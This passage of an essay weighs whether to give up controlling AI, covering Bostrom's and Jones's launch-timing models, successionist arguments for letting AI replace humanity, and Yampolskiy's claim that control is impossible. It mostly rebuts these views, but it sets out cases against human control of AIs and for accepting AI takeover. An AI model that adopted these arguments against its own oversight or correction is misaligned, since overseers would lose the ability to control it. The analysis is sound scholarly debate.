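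In these calculations, *x* is the chance of extinction, not the chance that the AI is misaligned. Bostrom suggests that the acceptable chance of misalignment could be even higher, perhaps 100%, because a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone. But this argument works only if the survivors live much longer than they otherwise would. If half of humanity died, as Greenblatt expects after an AI takeover, the survivors would each need to live another 80 years to keep the average remaining lifespan at 40 years. An AI that barely cared about people might let them live without curing their diseases.

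### How long to wait

Bostrom's next model adds the most obvious alternative to launching AI now or never, which is to delay the launch while safety research reduces the risk. The drawback of waiting is that some people will die before the launch who could otherwise have lived for centuries.

Let *p* be the risk of extinction if the launch happened today, and let *r* be the rate at which research reduces that risk. Over the next year, research adds about *r* × *p* to the chance of success. Meanwhile a fraction *m*₀ of people die, and each loses a chance of 1 − *p* of a very long life. Balancing the two, with a small correction for the life people enjoy while they wait, makes it best to keep waiting as long as

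*p* > (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

If research cuts the risk by 10% a year (from 50% to 45%, for example), people should launch once it falls to about 19%. If research halves the risk each year, they should wait until it falls to about 3%. The table lists some of the resulting delays.

| Yearly cut in risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% | Risk now 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
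| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years | 36 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years | 16 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

The longest delays are best when the risk starts high and research reduces it slowly but steadily. A long delay is unnecessary if research reduces the risk very quickly, and pointless if it does so very slowly. Never launching is best only when the risk is above 97% and research does almost nothing to reduce it.

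Never launching becomes the best choice in many more cases if people care less about the distant future than about the present. With a discount rate of 3% a year, a 1,400-year life is worth only about 33 years in present terms, and an ordinary remaining life of 40 years about 18. If safety research made no progress, launching would then be worse than never launching whenever the risk exceeded 44%. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately, and allowing for this aversion to risk somewhat lengthens most of the delays Bostrom calculates.

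He thinks the best time to pause is after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence but before they release it widely, because researchers could then study the system itself. In one scenario, researchers cut the risk at a yearly rate of 70% for the first few months, 25% for the next year and 5% for the five years after that. If the risk starts at 20% or 50%, the best pause lasts about 16 months. If it starts at 80% or more, the best pause lasts over six years.

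In another version of the model, nobody knows the risk at the start, and researchers run safety tests as they go. Launching soon if the system keeps passing and waiting if it keeps failing is then better than fixing a date in advance. Bostrom points out that this helps only if the people in charge are willing to let the results change their decision.

### No control compared with delay

The simplest model lends some support to abandoning efforts to control AI. Suppose that uncontrolled superintelligence has a 90% chance of killing everyone, and that survivors would live another 1,400 years on average. Launching it now would give each person an average of 140 more years (0.10 × 1,400), compared with 40 without it.

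But suppose that five years of safety work would cut the risk to 45%. In Bostrom's model about 12% of people would die during the delay, and the average person would get about five years of life from the waiting period itself. Adding what they could expect from the launch gives

5 + 0.88 × 0.55 × 1,400 ≈ 680 years.

Giving up control would therefore shorten the average person's life by about 540 years, though it would still be better than never building superintelligence. The safety work would be worthwhile even if it were much less successful. If five years of work reduced the risk only from 90% to 89%, the benefit would roughly equal the loss from the delay.

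The model probably also overestimates how many people would die while waiting. In it, 2.5% of people die every year, the constant rate that gives an average of 40 more years of life. The actual figure of 170,000 deaths a day is less than 0.8% of the world's population a year, since most people are still fairly young. During a short delay, perhaps a third as many people would die as Bostrom assumes.

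Waiting isn't always better, though. If the risk were only 5% and five years of work would halve it, launching now would give 1,330 years and waiting would give about 1,210. Someone who was sure that uncontrolled AI was fairly safe could use Bostrom's model to argue against a long delay. But it would be hard to be sure, because people normally find out how safe a system is by testing it and holding it back if it fails, which is a form of control.

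With a 3% discount rate, there is no longer a case for giving up control. Launching at a 90% risk is worth about 3 years of life in present terms. Waiting five years and launching at a 45% risk is worth 18 years, almost the same as never launching.

Every version of the model also assumes that somebody can choose the launch date. If nobody could hold back a dangerous system, knowing the best date would be useless. The model treats the launch as a single irreversible event, so it leaves out the benefit of being able to correct or switch off an AI afterwards. Both simplifications understate the value of control.

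### Whose survival counts

In 2021, Binder published a simpler model, which Bostrom cites. It leaves out individual lifespans and calculates the launch date that gives humanity the best chance of long-term survival. In the model, humanity faces a small yearly risk of extinction before the launch from other causes, such as engineered diseases or nuclear war. Binder assumes that an aligned superintelligence would end those dangers and that a misaligned one would kill everyone.

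People should wait as long as safety research raises the chance of a successful launch, in proportion, by more each year than the yearly risk from everything else. If that yearly risk is λ and research reduces the risk from AI at rate *r*, they should launch when the risk from AI has fallen to

λ / (λ + *r*).

With λ at 0.1% and *r* at 10%, Binder's formula allows a launch at a risk of up to about 1%, compared with about 19% in Bostrom's version. The formulas are almost the same, but in Binder's the danger of waiting is the extinction of humanity rather than the death of individuals. Binder's limit is lower because species die out far less often than individuals die.

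To see the difference, suppose the risk in the earlier example starts at 90% and continues to halve every five years, while other dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year.

| Launch date | Risk from AI at launch | Average years left for people now alive | Chance that humanity survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now, without control | 90% | 140 | 10% |
| After 5 years | 45% | 680 | 55% |
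| After 13 years | 15% | 870 | 84% |
| After 22 years | 4% | 790 | 94% |
| After 35 years | 0.7% | 600 | 96% |

The best delay is 13 years for people now alive and 35 years for humanity's survival. Launching now does very badly by both standards. Even a delay that is far too long for Bostrom's purposes gives people over four times as many years of life as an uncontrolled launch.

Binder's model also rules out never launching superintelligence. A constant risk of extinction from other causes would eventually kill everyone, so any gamble on superintelligence is better than waiting forever. This conclusion depends on the other risks staying constant, but people might reduce them without superintelligence.

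The launch date depends on who makes the decision. A government that saw a 1% yearly chance of being destroyed in a war would launch AI when the risk from it fell to about 9%, long before the best date for humanity. Binder concludes that sharing safety techniques could occasionally increase the danger. For example, a technique that lowered the risk from 15% to 8% might persuade such a government to launch when it would otherwise have waited.

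### Whether wealth is worth the risk

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; final journal version 2024), the economist Charles Jones supposes that AI would make consumption grow by 10% a year and have a 1% chance of causing extinction in each year that people used it. He says he made up the 1% because nobody knows the real figure.

To compare the two, he uses estimates that Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year. A 1% chance of losing that is equivalent to losing 6% of a year's consumption. The extra growth is worth 10%, so people should use the AI. But as they get richer, they have more to lose by dying and less use for extra money. They should stop once a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption, because the loss then equals the gain.

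How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number called γ. If γ is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much, and people should use the AI for 40 years, until they are 55 times richer, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, an extra dollar is worth a quarter as much after consumption doubles, and people should stop using it after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a total extinction risk of 4%.

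These answers are also very sensitive to the yearly risk. If it were 2% instead of 1%, the loss would be 12% and the gain still 10%, so people should stop immediately whatever γ is.

In Jones's other model, people face a one-time risk of extinction when they adopt the AI. The table shows the highest risk they should accept for various benefits. In the last column, AI also halves the yearly death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

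| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth isn't worth a 10% risk of extinction, because there is a limit to how much better off consumption can make people. But the benefit of longer life doesn't shrink as people get richer. Jones observes that lower mortality and extinction are "in the same units", since both are about people staying alive.

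This also explains most of the gap between Jones's low numbers and Bostrom's high ones. Bostrom assumes AI would multiply life expectancy by 35, whereas Jones assumes it would at most double it. Someone who expects AI to make people much richer but not to extend their lives much has little reason to accept even the risks that the median AI researcher reported in surveys. The strongest case for taking a large risk therefore depends on how much AI would improve medicine, and on whether those improvements require superintelligence.

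The same valuation of life supports spending a great deal on safety. Jones values an American life at about $10 million. Avoiding a 1% chance of extinction would then be worth $100,000 to each person, or two and a half years of average consumption. In later work, he found that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk from AI would be best in most of his scenarios, even if future generations were given no weight.

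Jones acknowledges that his 2023 models leave out such spending and that it might be best to delay AI until people can make it safer. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, an extension by Tom Houlden, adds safety progress and the option of a pause. After correcting an error in his code in August 2025, Houlden found that some pausing was best for certain values.

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue that faster technological progress can lower the total risk of extinction, because humanity spends less time at each dangerous stage and richer societies are willing to sacrifice more for safety. But they make exceptions for extreme policy failures and for cases where the acceleration itself creates danger. Giving up any attempt to control AI looks like such a failure, so their argument supports combining faster progress with good safety policy rather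 than abandoning that policy.

### Objections to the gamble

Jones treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person has the same chance of dying either way. He notes that many people would think extinction is worse. One reader used the same equivalence to portray the 97% threshold in Bostrom's paper as monstrous.

The reader imagined killing 97% of humanity for certain so that the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years. In Bostrom's simplest model, this is exactly as good as a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone lives for 1,400 years. Nearly everyone would find the mass killing horrifying. But anyone who cares even slightly about humanity's survival should prefer the killing to the gamble, because it leaves about 240 million people who could have children. The reader argued that if the killing is unacceptable,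 the gamble is too.

Bostrom answered that he had never meant to call a 97% risk acceptable. The simplest model shows only that launching would raise life expectancy, and his later models include some of the factors it omits. He also thought there might be a moral difference between killing people in a lottery and allowing a technology to develop. A lottery would also produce very unequal results, with some people living for centuries because others had died.

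These are fair distinctions, but they don't remove the problem. The reader pointed out that the later models also allow very dangerous launches. For example, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, it is best in these models to launch when the risk is still 32%. The distinction between killing people and allowing them to die is also rather weak when developers know that what they are about to release has a one-in-three chance of killing everyone.

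Bostrom does discuss ways to extend life without superintelligence, though other readers complained that he had neglected them. If people became confident that medicine would soon slow age-related decline by 90%, he says, it might make sense to wait 50 years for safer AI, because fewer of them would die in that time than now die in ten years. In one of his tables, he assumes that the death rate falls to 1/1,400 a year before the launch. With a low discount rate and an initial risk of 80%, the best pause is then about 34 years in one scenario.

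Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely such medical progress is. When readers raised this, he agreed that better longevity medicine, or better ways to preserve bodies after death in the hope of reviving people, would be good reasons to delay. But he said that progress on ageing had been slow and that hardly anyone signs up for preservation. Specialised AI might still speed up medical research without anyone releasing an uncontrolled superintelligence, and even a moderate chance of that would be a reason to wait longer than most of his tables suggest.

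The exclusion of future generations drew the most criticism. One commenter observed that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to gamble humanity's existence on any slim chance of immortality, in which case we would probably not be here. Giving even a little weight to future generations changes the answer considerably. In the table of launch dates above, waiting 22 years instead of 13 would reduce the life expectancy of people now alive by less than a tenth and lower the risk of AI-caused extinction from 15% to about 4%.

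Some readers defended Bostrom by pointing out that people mostly care about those already alive. Birth rates are falling, and governments spend far more on present citizens than on the distant future. These facts are good evidence that people care less about future generations, but they don't show that people would be indifferent to having none.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom mostly considers people's wellbeing and ignores their other preferences. He thinks most ordinary people, if asked what chance of dying in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000, would find the question absurd rather than name a percentage. Many also want their children to grow up and the world to continue. Bostrom does discuss concern for relatives but expects it to have little overall effect, because old people care about their grandchildren and young people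 care about their grandparents.

Häggström also thinks nobody should take such a gamble with everyone's lives without permission. Requiring every person on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent. This is a serious omission if the paper is supposed to guide policy, because most people couldn't refuse to be affected by superintelligence the way a patient can refuse surgery.

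Bostrom denies that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* recommends a policy by itself. In a comment under the paper, he wrote that he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting view is correct or "the one I would all-things-considered endorse". He thinks it could be one part of a more plausible moral view, like one party in a parliament, and that philosophers can make progress by working out what each part implies. He had planned a similar analysis that counted future generations but left it for later.

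Häggström calls this a "motte-and-bailey" tactic, which means making a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when somebody objects. He worries that politicians and AI executives will remember the surgery analogy and forget the qualifications. The motte-and-bailey charge seems unfair, because the paper's title includes "existing people" and its text repeats that limitation several times. But his worry is reasonable, since "swift to harbor" is much easier to remember than a discount rate, and a developer who wanted to go faster could quote it and leave out the second half of the phrase.

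## Ethical arguments for accepting replacement by AI

Bostrom and Jones treat human extinction as a loss and ask what benefits would be worth the risk. Some people don't think it would be much of a loss, provided that AIs lived on after us. Andrew Critch, who described the production web, named this view successionism. Successionists think AI replacing humanity would be acceptable, or even good.

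Successionists are few, but some help to build AI. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium in New York in September 2025 about building a "worthy successor" to humanity. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. When a former congressman said he wanted AI to remain a tool, the organiser, Daniel Faggella, told him that he was probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed. Some guests hoped to merge with machines, while a researcher from a major AI company was content for no humans to survive. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* quotes the virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier, who thinks that believers are rare but hold positions "of great influence".

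Successionists claim that AI will inevitably replace humans, that this would be good, and that people have no right to prevent it. These claims are easy to confuse, but any of them could be true without the others. Death is inevitable, for example, but that doesn't make it good. And people can be entitled to refuse something that would do good overall, as a healthy person can refuse to give a kidney to a stranger.

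### AIs as our children

The roboticist Hans Moravec made the most appealing case for succession. His 1988 book *Mind Children* described intelligent machines as humanity's "artificial progeny". The machines of the time still needed constant care, like newborns, but he expected them to become as complex as people within a century and then to surpass us. He thought they would usurp the human race, but he didn't regard this as oblivion, because they would grow out of human culture and share our goals. In a 1995 *Wired* interview quoted by Elon University, he said robots were "much more likely to resurrect us than our biological children are".

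Most parents hope that their children will outlive and outdo them. But children don't normally cause their parents' deaths, so comparing AIs to children gives us more reason to accept being surpassed by AIs than being killed by them. The comparison also assumes that AIs will share our goals, which contradicts step 2 of the argument for extinction.

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks people can choose whether to see AIs as offspring to be proud of or as strangers to fear. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replied in *Richard Sutton* that kinship wouldn't be enough, because the Nazis were human too and nobody would be comfortable leaving the world to a generation of them. Patel is right that how our successors behave matters more than whether we call them family.

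### Machines without our vices

The philosopher Eric Dietrich, in *After the Humans are Gone*, thinks humans should die out because they do too much harm. He compares humanity to an asteroid and cites the biologist E. O. Wilson's 2002 estimate that, at current rates of destruction, half of all species would be extinct in a century. He also points to people's cruelty to each other, which he blames largely on evolution. For example, he says that having a stepfather is the best predictor of child abuse, and compares this with langur monkeys, whose new dominant males kill infants fathered by their predecessors. He argues that if such behaviour is part of human nature, education won't remove it.

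In *Homo sapiens 2.0*, Dietrich argues that this is a duty. He thinks people ought to become more moral, by which he means realising that other beings matter just as they themselves do. He calls this the "Copernican turn", because it means discovering that one isn't the centre of the universe. In his view, people never complete it because evolution left them with strong preferences for their relatives and their own group. Machines wouldn't have that past and could complete it at once. He concludes that we should build machines that have only what is good about us, and then arrange our own extinction.

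Dietrich considers the objection that such machines would produce no art or profound science, because they would inherit a purely scientific picture of the world and never feel awe. He answers that the unsolved problems of philosophy, such as why consciousness exists, would still be enough to make them wonder.

The last step of Dietrich's argument, that people should then leave, is the weaker part. If the machines were as good as he expects, they could live alongside people and help restrain the worst of us. He says they wouldn't kill us, because they would be our moral superiors, so he isn't defending an AI that kills people. He also doesn't explain how billions of people would come to leave voluntarily. He thinks our existence would by then be "at best pointless", but the birth of somebody better doesn't make a person's life pointless.

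He is also too pessimistic about how well people can behave given their evolved nature. Jamaica's murder rate has been more than a hundred times Japan's, although people in both countries have the same evolutionary past. His concern for other species also counts against uncontrolled AI, because if AIs overheated the Earth or broke down the biosphere for materials, they would kill animals as well as people.

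### The scale of the universe

The computer scientist Hugo de Garis argued that in a universe so large, where our galaxy alone has hundreds of billions of stars, the fate of one species on one planet hardly mattered compared with the creation of godlike machines. In his book *The Artilect War* (2005), he predicted that people who wanted to build such machines would go to war with people who didn't, and that billions would die.

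But if the size of the galaxy made eight billion deaths trivial, it would make every murder trivial too. The first AIs would live on the same small planet as humans. Even if they later spread to other stars, having more of them would be valuable only if their existence were good in some way.

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, bases the cosmic argument on physics. The physicist Guillaume Verdon founded the movement under the name Beff Jezos, and The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* dates his announcement of it to May 2022. According to *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, matter tends to arrange itself to capture more useful energy and turn it into disorder, and this tendency produced life and intelligence. The movement regards capitalism as a form of intelligence. Its followers want to help this "will of the universe" produce larger and more intelligent civilisations, and have "no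 particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

One reader replied with a story about a doctor who won't treat a woman's cancer because her body's nutrients would be useful to younger living things. Even if the doctor is right about the nutrients, that doesn't give her a reason to die. Similarly, knowing from physics what matter tends to do doesn't tell us what is worth wanting. Hardly anyone thinks a wildfire is better than the forest it burns, even though the fire releases energy much faster.

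It isn't clear that Verdon would welcome human extinction. In the discussion of *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a reader complained that the essay focused on what Yudkowsky thinks Verdon believes, and the reader recommended the movement's own text. That text argues that intelligence must move into machines to reach the stars, which is compatible with people surviving on Earth, but it includes no call to ensure their survival.

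### Whether it will happen anyway

Sutton told Patel that succession is inevitable, and gave four reasons.

1. Humanity has no government or shared view that could decide how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Recent progress makes the second and third claims easy to believe. The first is true but too weak to support Sutton's conclusion, because governments can agree on one prohibition without agreeing about anything else. Scientists have known how to clone mammals since 1996, but dozens of countries have banned human cloning and no human clone has been confirmed. But AI offers far more money and military power than cloning, so a ban on superintelligence would be much harder to maintain.

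As for the fourth, gaining power doesn't have to mean killing everyone else. According to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Google's Blaise Agüera y Arcas went further at a 2023 event with Sutton, where he thought there were virtually no cases in history of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. That is too strong if human hunters wiped out most of the large mammals of the Americas, though those hunters weren't trying to exterminate anything. Sutton concludes that power will pass to AIs or to "augmented humans", and in the second case humanity might not die out.

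Even if replacement by AI is inevitable, it could still be delayed. About 130 million people are born each year, so at that rate, delaying extinction by a century would allow about 13 billion more people to live. Replacement could also go better or worse, as Sutton agrees. He is open to change partly because he thinks the present world is "pretty bad", but Patel pointed out that a Russian who disliked the tsar still had good reason to ask what kind of revolution was being proposed.

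### Whether people may refuse

Google co-founder Larry Page made the best-known moral charge against people who want to keep control of AI. At Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015, he argued that digital life was the desirable next step in "cosmic evolution", as Landymore recounts. When Musk disagreed, Page accused him of "speciesism", according to Vox. The word, formed by analogy with racism, means favouring one's own species merely because it is one's own.

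If an AI can suffer, being made of silicon doesn't justify ignoring its suffering. That is a strong argument against cruelty to AIs, but it doesn't show that people should let AIs replace them. Someone who rejects racism thinks that all peoples have an equal claim to live, and would be appalled by the idea that one people should die out because another was more talented. By the same reasoning, someone who rejects speciesism should think that people have as good a claim to go on living as any AI has.

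Sutton objects to controlling powerful AIs. He has argued that keeping them as slaves would be wrong and that it is arrogant to assume human goals are the best ones. He asks whether parents would want a button that could turn off a misbehaving child. However, he wouldn't give full autonomy to some systems, such as self-driving cars.

Parents restrain their children, even though children are for many years too weak to do much damage, and adults remain subject to laws and police. Rifat reports that Sutton would treat some AIs more like citizens than tools, but citizens have to obey laws too. Even if AIs deserved rights that made it wrong to own or mistreat them, people could still be justified in keeping the ability to stop them. And if it would be wrong to create such beings and then confine them, one solution is not to create them until people know how to live with them safely.

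Nina Panickssery, who has written against successionism, defends a preference for one's own kind. On this view, people don't have to prove they are better than AIs to refuse to be replaced, just as parents don't have to prove their child is cleverer than the neighbours' to feed it first. Such a preference can justify self-defence without justifying cruelty.

I think this is the best answer to the demand that humanity justify its existence. It won't persuade someone who feels no closer to the humans of the distant future than to AIs, and it gives AIs no reason to spare us, since they might prefer their own kind too. But it is enough to reject the claim that people have no right to resist.

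### What would be bad about extinction

Nearly everyone agrees that it would be terrible for an AI to kill eight billion people against their will. Philosophers disagree about whether human extinction would be bad in any way apart from the suffering and early deaths.

Some people think there would be nothing bad about humanity slowly dying out if everyone freely chose not to have children. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argues that extinction wouldn't be wrong if it did no harm to existing people against their will. This resembles the person-affecting view that Bostrom used for his calculations. A violent extinction would still be terrible on this view, because people's deaths would count, and so would their fear and grief as they learned that everyone they loved was about to die.

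Others think that extinction would also be bad because of everything it would prevent. Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than that between peace and the first war, because only the second war would end human history. In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that 500 trillion more people could live if humanity lasted another ten million years. That is more than 60,000 times today's population. On an impersonal view, which counts possible future lives as well as present ones, losing those future lives could be far worse than the deaths themselves. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler adds that there would be no more singing, friendship or jokes, which is a loss that doesn't depend on counting lives.

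A few philosophers think a world without people would be better. David Benatar argues that people who never exist avoid all pain and are not deprived of pleasure. Others point to human poverty and violence, or to the harm people do to animals. But most people who hold this view, including Benatar, reject killing and want humanity to end only through people choosing not to have children.

The table applies these views to three possible endings.

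| What makes extinction bad | AI kills everyone and nothing conscious remains | People freely stop having children and nothing conscious remains | AI kills everyone and happy, conscious AIs remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only how it happens | Terrible | Not bad | Terrible |
| Also what is lost | Even worse | Very bad | Terrible, but the AIs might make up for much of the loss |
| Only how it happens; a world without people is better | Terrible deaths, then a better world | Good | Terrible deaths, then a world that depends on whether the AIs suffer |

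Surprisingly, successionism gets its strongest support from people who care about lost future lives, who also have the strongest reason to fear extinction. If AIs could have good lives and there could be vastly more of them than of us, their happiness might outweigh even eight billion deaths. Some philosophers in this group define humanity broadly enough to include such AIs. Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill, for example, count descendants whose moral status is at least comparable to ours, even if they aren't biological. By that definition, an AI could kill every living person without causing "human extinction", so two people who both say they want to prevent extinction may want very different things.

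People who think the world would be better without humans have less reason to welcome replacement by AI than they might expect. Conscious AIs could also suffer, perhaps in much greater numbers, and no humans would be left to stop it.

### Consent

Häggström complained that nobody had asked the world's people whether they would take Bostrom's gamble. His complaint applies even more strongly to succession, because Bostrom at least offers people a chance of a much longer life in return. At the New York symposium, a biologist who wanted humans to merge with AI said that only a select group would make it through the change, but didn't explain how the others would benefit.

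Sutton told Patel that change should be voluntary, not imposed on people, and called this "a very important point". This concession is bigger than it seems, because if replacement had to be voluntary for everyone, humanity would die out only if practically everyone agreed. Any community that wanted to carry on could do so, and a few thousand people would be enough to keep the species going.

He also observes that most people already have little influence over governments or nuclear weapons, but this is a better reason to increase their influence than to remove it.

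### Whether the successors would be worth anything

In a 2015 talk, Sutton imagined that safety measures had failed and AI had killed us all, and asked whether it would be so bad if humans weren't the final form of intelligent life. *Can Humanity Survive AI* quotes his later explanation that our understanding and consciousness "can go on without meat humans". The argument works only if the AIs have experiences and care about something worthwhile, and being more intelligent than people doesn't guarantee either.

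Bostrom has warned that a highly advanced civilisation might contain nobody who experiences anything, which he called a "Disneyland without children". Its machines could build cities and make scientific discoveries without enjoying any of it. Even if they were conscious, they might not value humour, love or art. People enjoy these things because of how our ancestors evolved, and an AI that competed mainly on efficiency might have no reason to keep them. According to the orthogonality thesis, high intelligence is also compatible with almost any goal, so a superintelligence could devote a galaxy to making paperclips.

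Dietrich, a successionist, thinks consciousness comes "for free" with human-level intelligence, because people are conscious and are machines of a sort. But he also admits that nobody knows which mechanisms produce consciousness. The human case shows only that intelligence and consciousness can go together. A machine might be intelligent without being conscious, much as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings.

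The e/acc founders expect conscious AIs to outcompete "zombie" AIs, which are intelligent but not conscious, so they tell people not to worry about zombie AIs. They offer no evidence for this expectation. If consciousness used energy without making an AI more effective, competition would tend to remove it.

The AI company researcher at the symposium took comfort in the thought that the human spirit would live on in AIs even if people didn't, because AIs learn from human writing. But libraries also preserve human writing, and that would be little comfort if no people were left to read it.

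AI successors might be conscious, happy, and better than us in every way that matters, but nobody knows how to check. Someone who let AI replace humanity on the assumption that it was conscious could be giving up eight billion lives for nothing. The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio described what Page and Sutton want as "playing dice".

### Why a successionist might want control

Anyone who wants a worthy successor to humanity has a reason to care which AIs people build. Dietrich says that concern for others doesn't follow from intelligence, as the number of clever, evil people shows, so developers would have to add it. They would presumably also have to test for it and hold back the machines that lacked it, which is a form of control.

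A world without control would probably also undo Dietrich's plan. He blames human vices on evolution and wants machines that did not evolve. If Hendrycks is right, natural selection among uncontrolled AIs would favour the selfish ones, which would give them the kind of evolutionary past Dietrich wanted them to avoid. Today's AIs also learn from human writing, which contains plenty of the racism and cruelty he hoped to leave behind.

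Successionists could reply that people are the wrong judges of AIs' values. If medieval scholars had been able to fix the values of all later generations, they would have fixed some terrible ones, and we might make the same mistake with AIs. Sutton asks whether there are any universal values that people could teach, and expects that children will always develop values that seem strange to their parents. The e/acc founders trust competition to find better answers than any planner could.

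Patel responded that parents can teach a child to be honest and to refuse to do harm without settling what morality is or planning the child's career. Sutton seemed to accept this, as long as change was voluntary. His view is then closer to raising a child who later becomes independent than to having no control at all. Trusting competition is riskier, because it favors whatever spreads, which needn't be conscious or kind.

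A successionist who counts future lives also has little reason to hurry. Suppose worthy successors could flourish for a billion years. Waiting a thousand years to build them properly would use up only a millionth of that time, so it would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of success by more than one in a million. Bostrom made a similar calculation in 2003 and concluded that, for someone who wants as many good lives as possible, lowering existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years.

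The successionist's best remaining reason to give up control early is the fear that people would otherwise never do it. This fear is reasonable, because people tend to hold on to power. If there were a 5% chance that people who kept control would suppress worthy successors forever, keeping control would be worthwhile only if it raised the chance of getting worthy successors by more than that. But people who keep control for now can still give it up later, while people who hand it to a superintelligence that turns out to be unworthy probably couldn't get it back.

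## Arguments that trying to control AI does more harm than good

Someone can want humanity to survive and still think that trying to control AI is a mistake. The attempt might be hopeless. It might also let AI grow more dangerous before failing, provoke a needless conflict with AI, or give a few people enormous power. These are serious worries, but most people who raise them don't conclude that humanity should leave AI uncontrolled.

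### If control is impossible

Yampolskiy has argued for a decade that control will fail. In *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016) wrote that every security system eventually fails. People can usually repair ordinary software after an attack, but one failure of a superintelligence might leave no chance to recover, so its safeguards would have to work every time.

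In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2022) argues that nobody can fully control superintelligence, even in principle. Testing can reveal a program's faults but can't prove that it has none. A mathematical proof of safety would need a complete model of the world in which the AI acts, and developers would need a new proof whenever the AI changed itself. A supervising AI would have to be at least as intelligent as the AI it supervised, and people would then have to supervise it too. Yampolskiy also quotes the argument that if somebody built a perfectly safe AI, somebody else could copy the program, remove its safeguards and release the result.

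He thinks control would cause trouble even if it worked, because people can give foolish or malicious orders. He also argues that anyone who believes AI can be controlled has to prove it. *There is no Proof that AI can be Controlled*, his publisher's announcement of a later book, adds that nobody should develop AI without such a proof.

Most of these arguments are about perfect control of any possible AI, which is more than people need. No general procedure can check whether an arbitrary program will obey a set of rules, but developers may be able to choose a program they can check. Yampolskiy himself says that a simple tic-tac-toe program is fully controllable. A superintelligence would be vastly harder to check, but nobody has proved that every possible design for one would be impossible to check.

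A supervisor doesn't always have to be more intelligent than the people being supervised. Hospital managers can't perform surgery, but they can compare surgeons' death rates, ask other surgeons for an opinion and suspend someone. This example offers only limited reassurance about AI, because surgeons seldom want to escape supervision and can't outwit everyone at once. The argument about copies is sound, but it supports more control, because people would have to guard both the program and the computers that could run it.

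Yampolskiy includes opponents who think he is giving up too early. Paul Christiano observes that well-defined problems in computer science usually get a solution, or a proof that they have none, within about ten years. A few years without a solution is therefore weak evidence that there isn't one. Christiano adds that a proof of impossibility would be useful, because nobody wants to build an unaligned AI and countries might find it easier to agree not to build one. Yudkowsky's pessimism is mostly about time. He once said that he would feel very relaxed if people had 200 years to work on the problem and no penalty for failure.

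The claim that every system fails eventually also proves less than it seems to, because whether failure is certain depends on whether safety keeps improving fast enough. That can't be determined from a general rule about security. If control has a 1% chance of failing each year, it has a 63% chance of failing within a century. If the yearly chance is 0.1%, the chance over a century is under 10%. If the yearly chance starts at 1% but halves every year as people learn, the total chance of failure never exceeds 2%.

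Yampolskiy isn't consistent about how much imperfect safety is worth. In the 2022 paper, he denies that safety can be partial when humanity's existence is at stake. The book announcement quotes him as saying that people can make AI safer in proportion to their efforts, and that this is a lot better than doing nothing. The second view is right, since a 1% risk of extinction is far better than a 50% risk. It weakens his demand for a complete proof, but it is still reasonable to demand very strong evidence before anyone builds a superintelligence. Either way, his argument is against building one, and it doesn't support building one without trying to control it.

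### If safety measures only delay the fall

*AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2024), by the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne, also assumes that failure is certain. It describes a rock climber who is bound to fall and who, four feet up, asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent her fall, but it will let her climb higher first, so it would be kinder to refuse. By the same reasoning, safety measures would only delay AI's failure until it is more powerful and can do more harm.

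1. AI is certain to have a serious safety failure, such as one that directly kills at least 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result is likely to be.
3. Safety measures put off the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. People shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things worse.

If all four premises are true, people shouldn't make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, because the reasoning looks sound but the conclusion is very hard to believe. They don't object to safety measures in general. Sterilising a scalpel, for example, doesn't help scalpels become more dangerous, so the third premise is false in that case.

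A made-up example helps show what the argument depends on. Suppose that a weak AI would kill 100 million people if it failed and a strong one would kill all eight billion. Suppose also that AI would fail while it is weak unless safety measures delayed the failure until it is strong.

| Assumption | Expected deaths without safety measures | Expected deaths with safety measures |
|---|---|---|
| The strong AI is certain to fail | 100 million | 8 billion |
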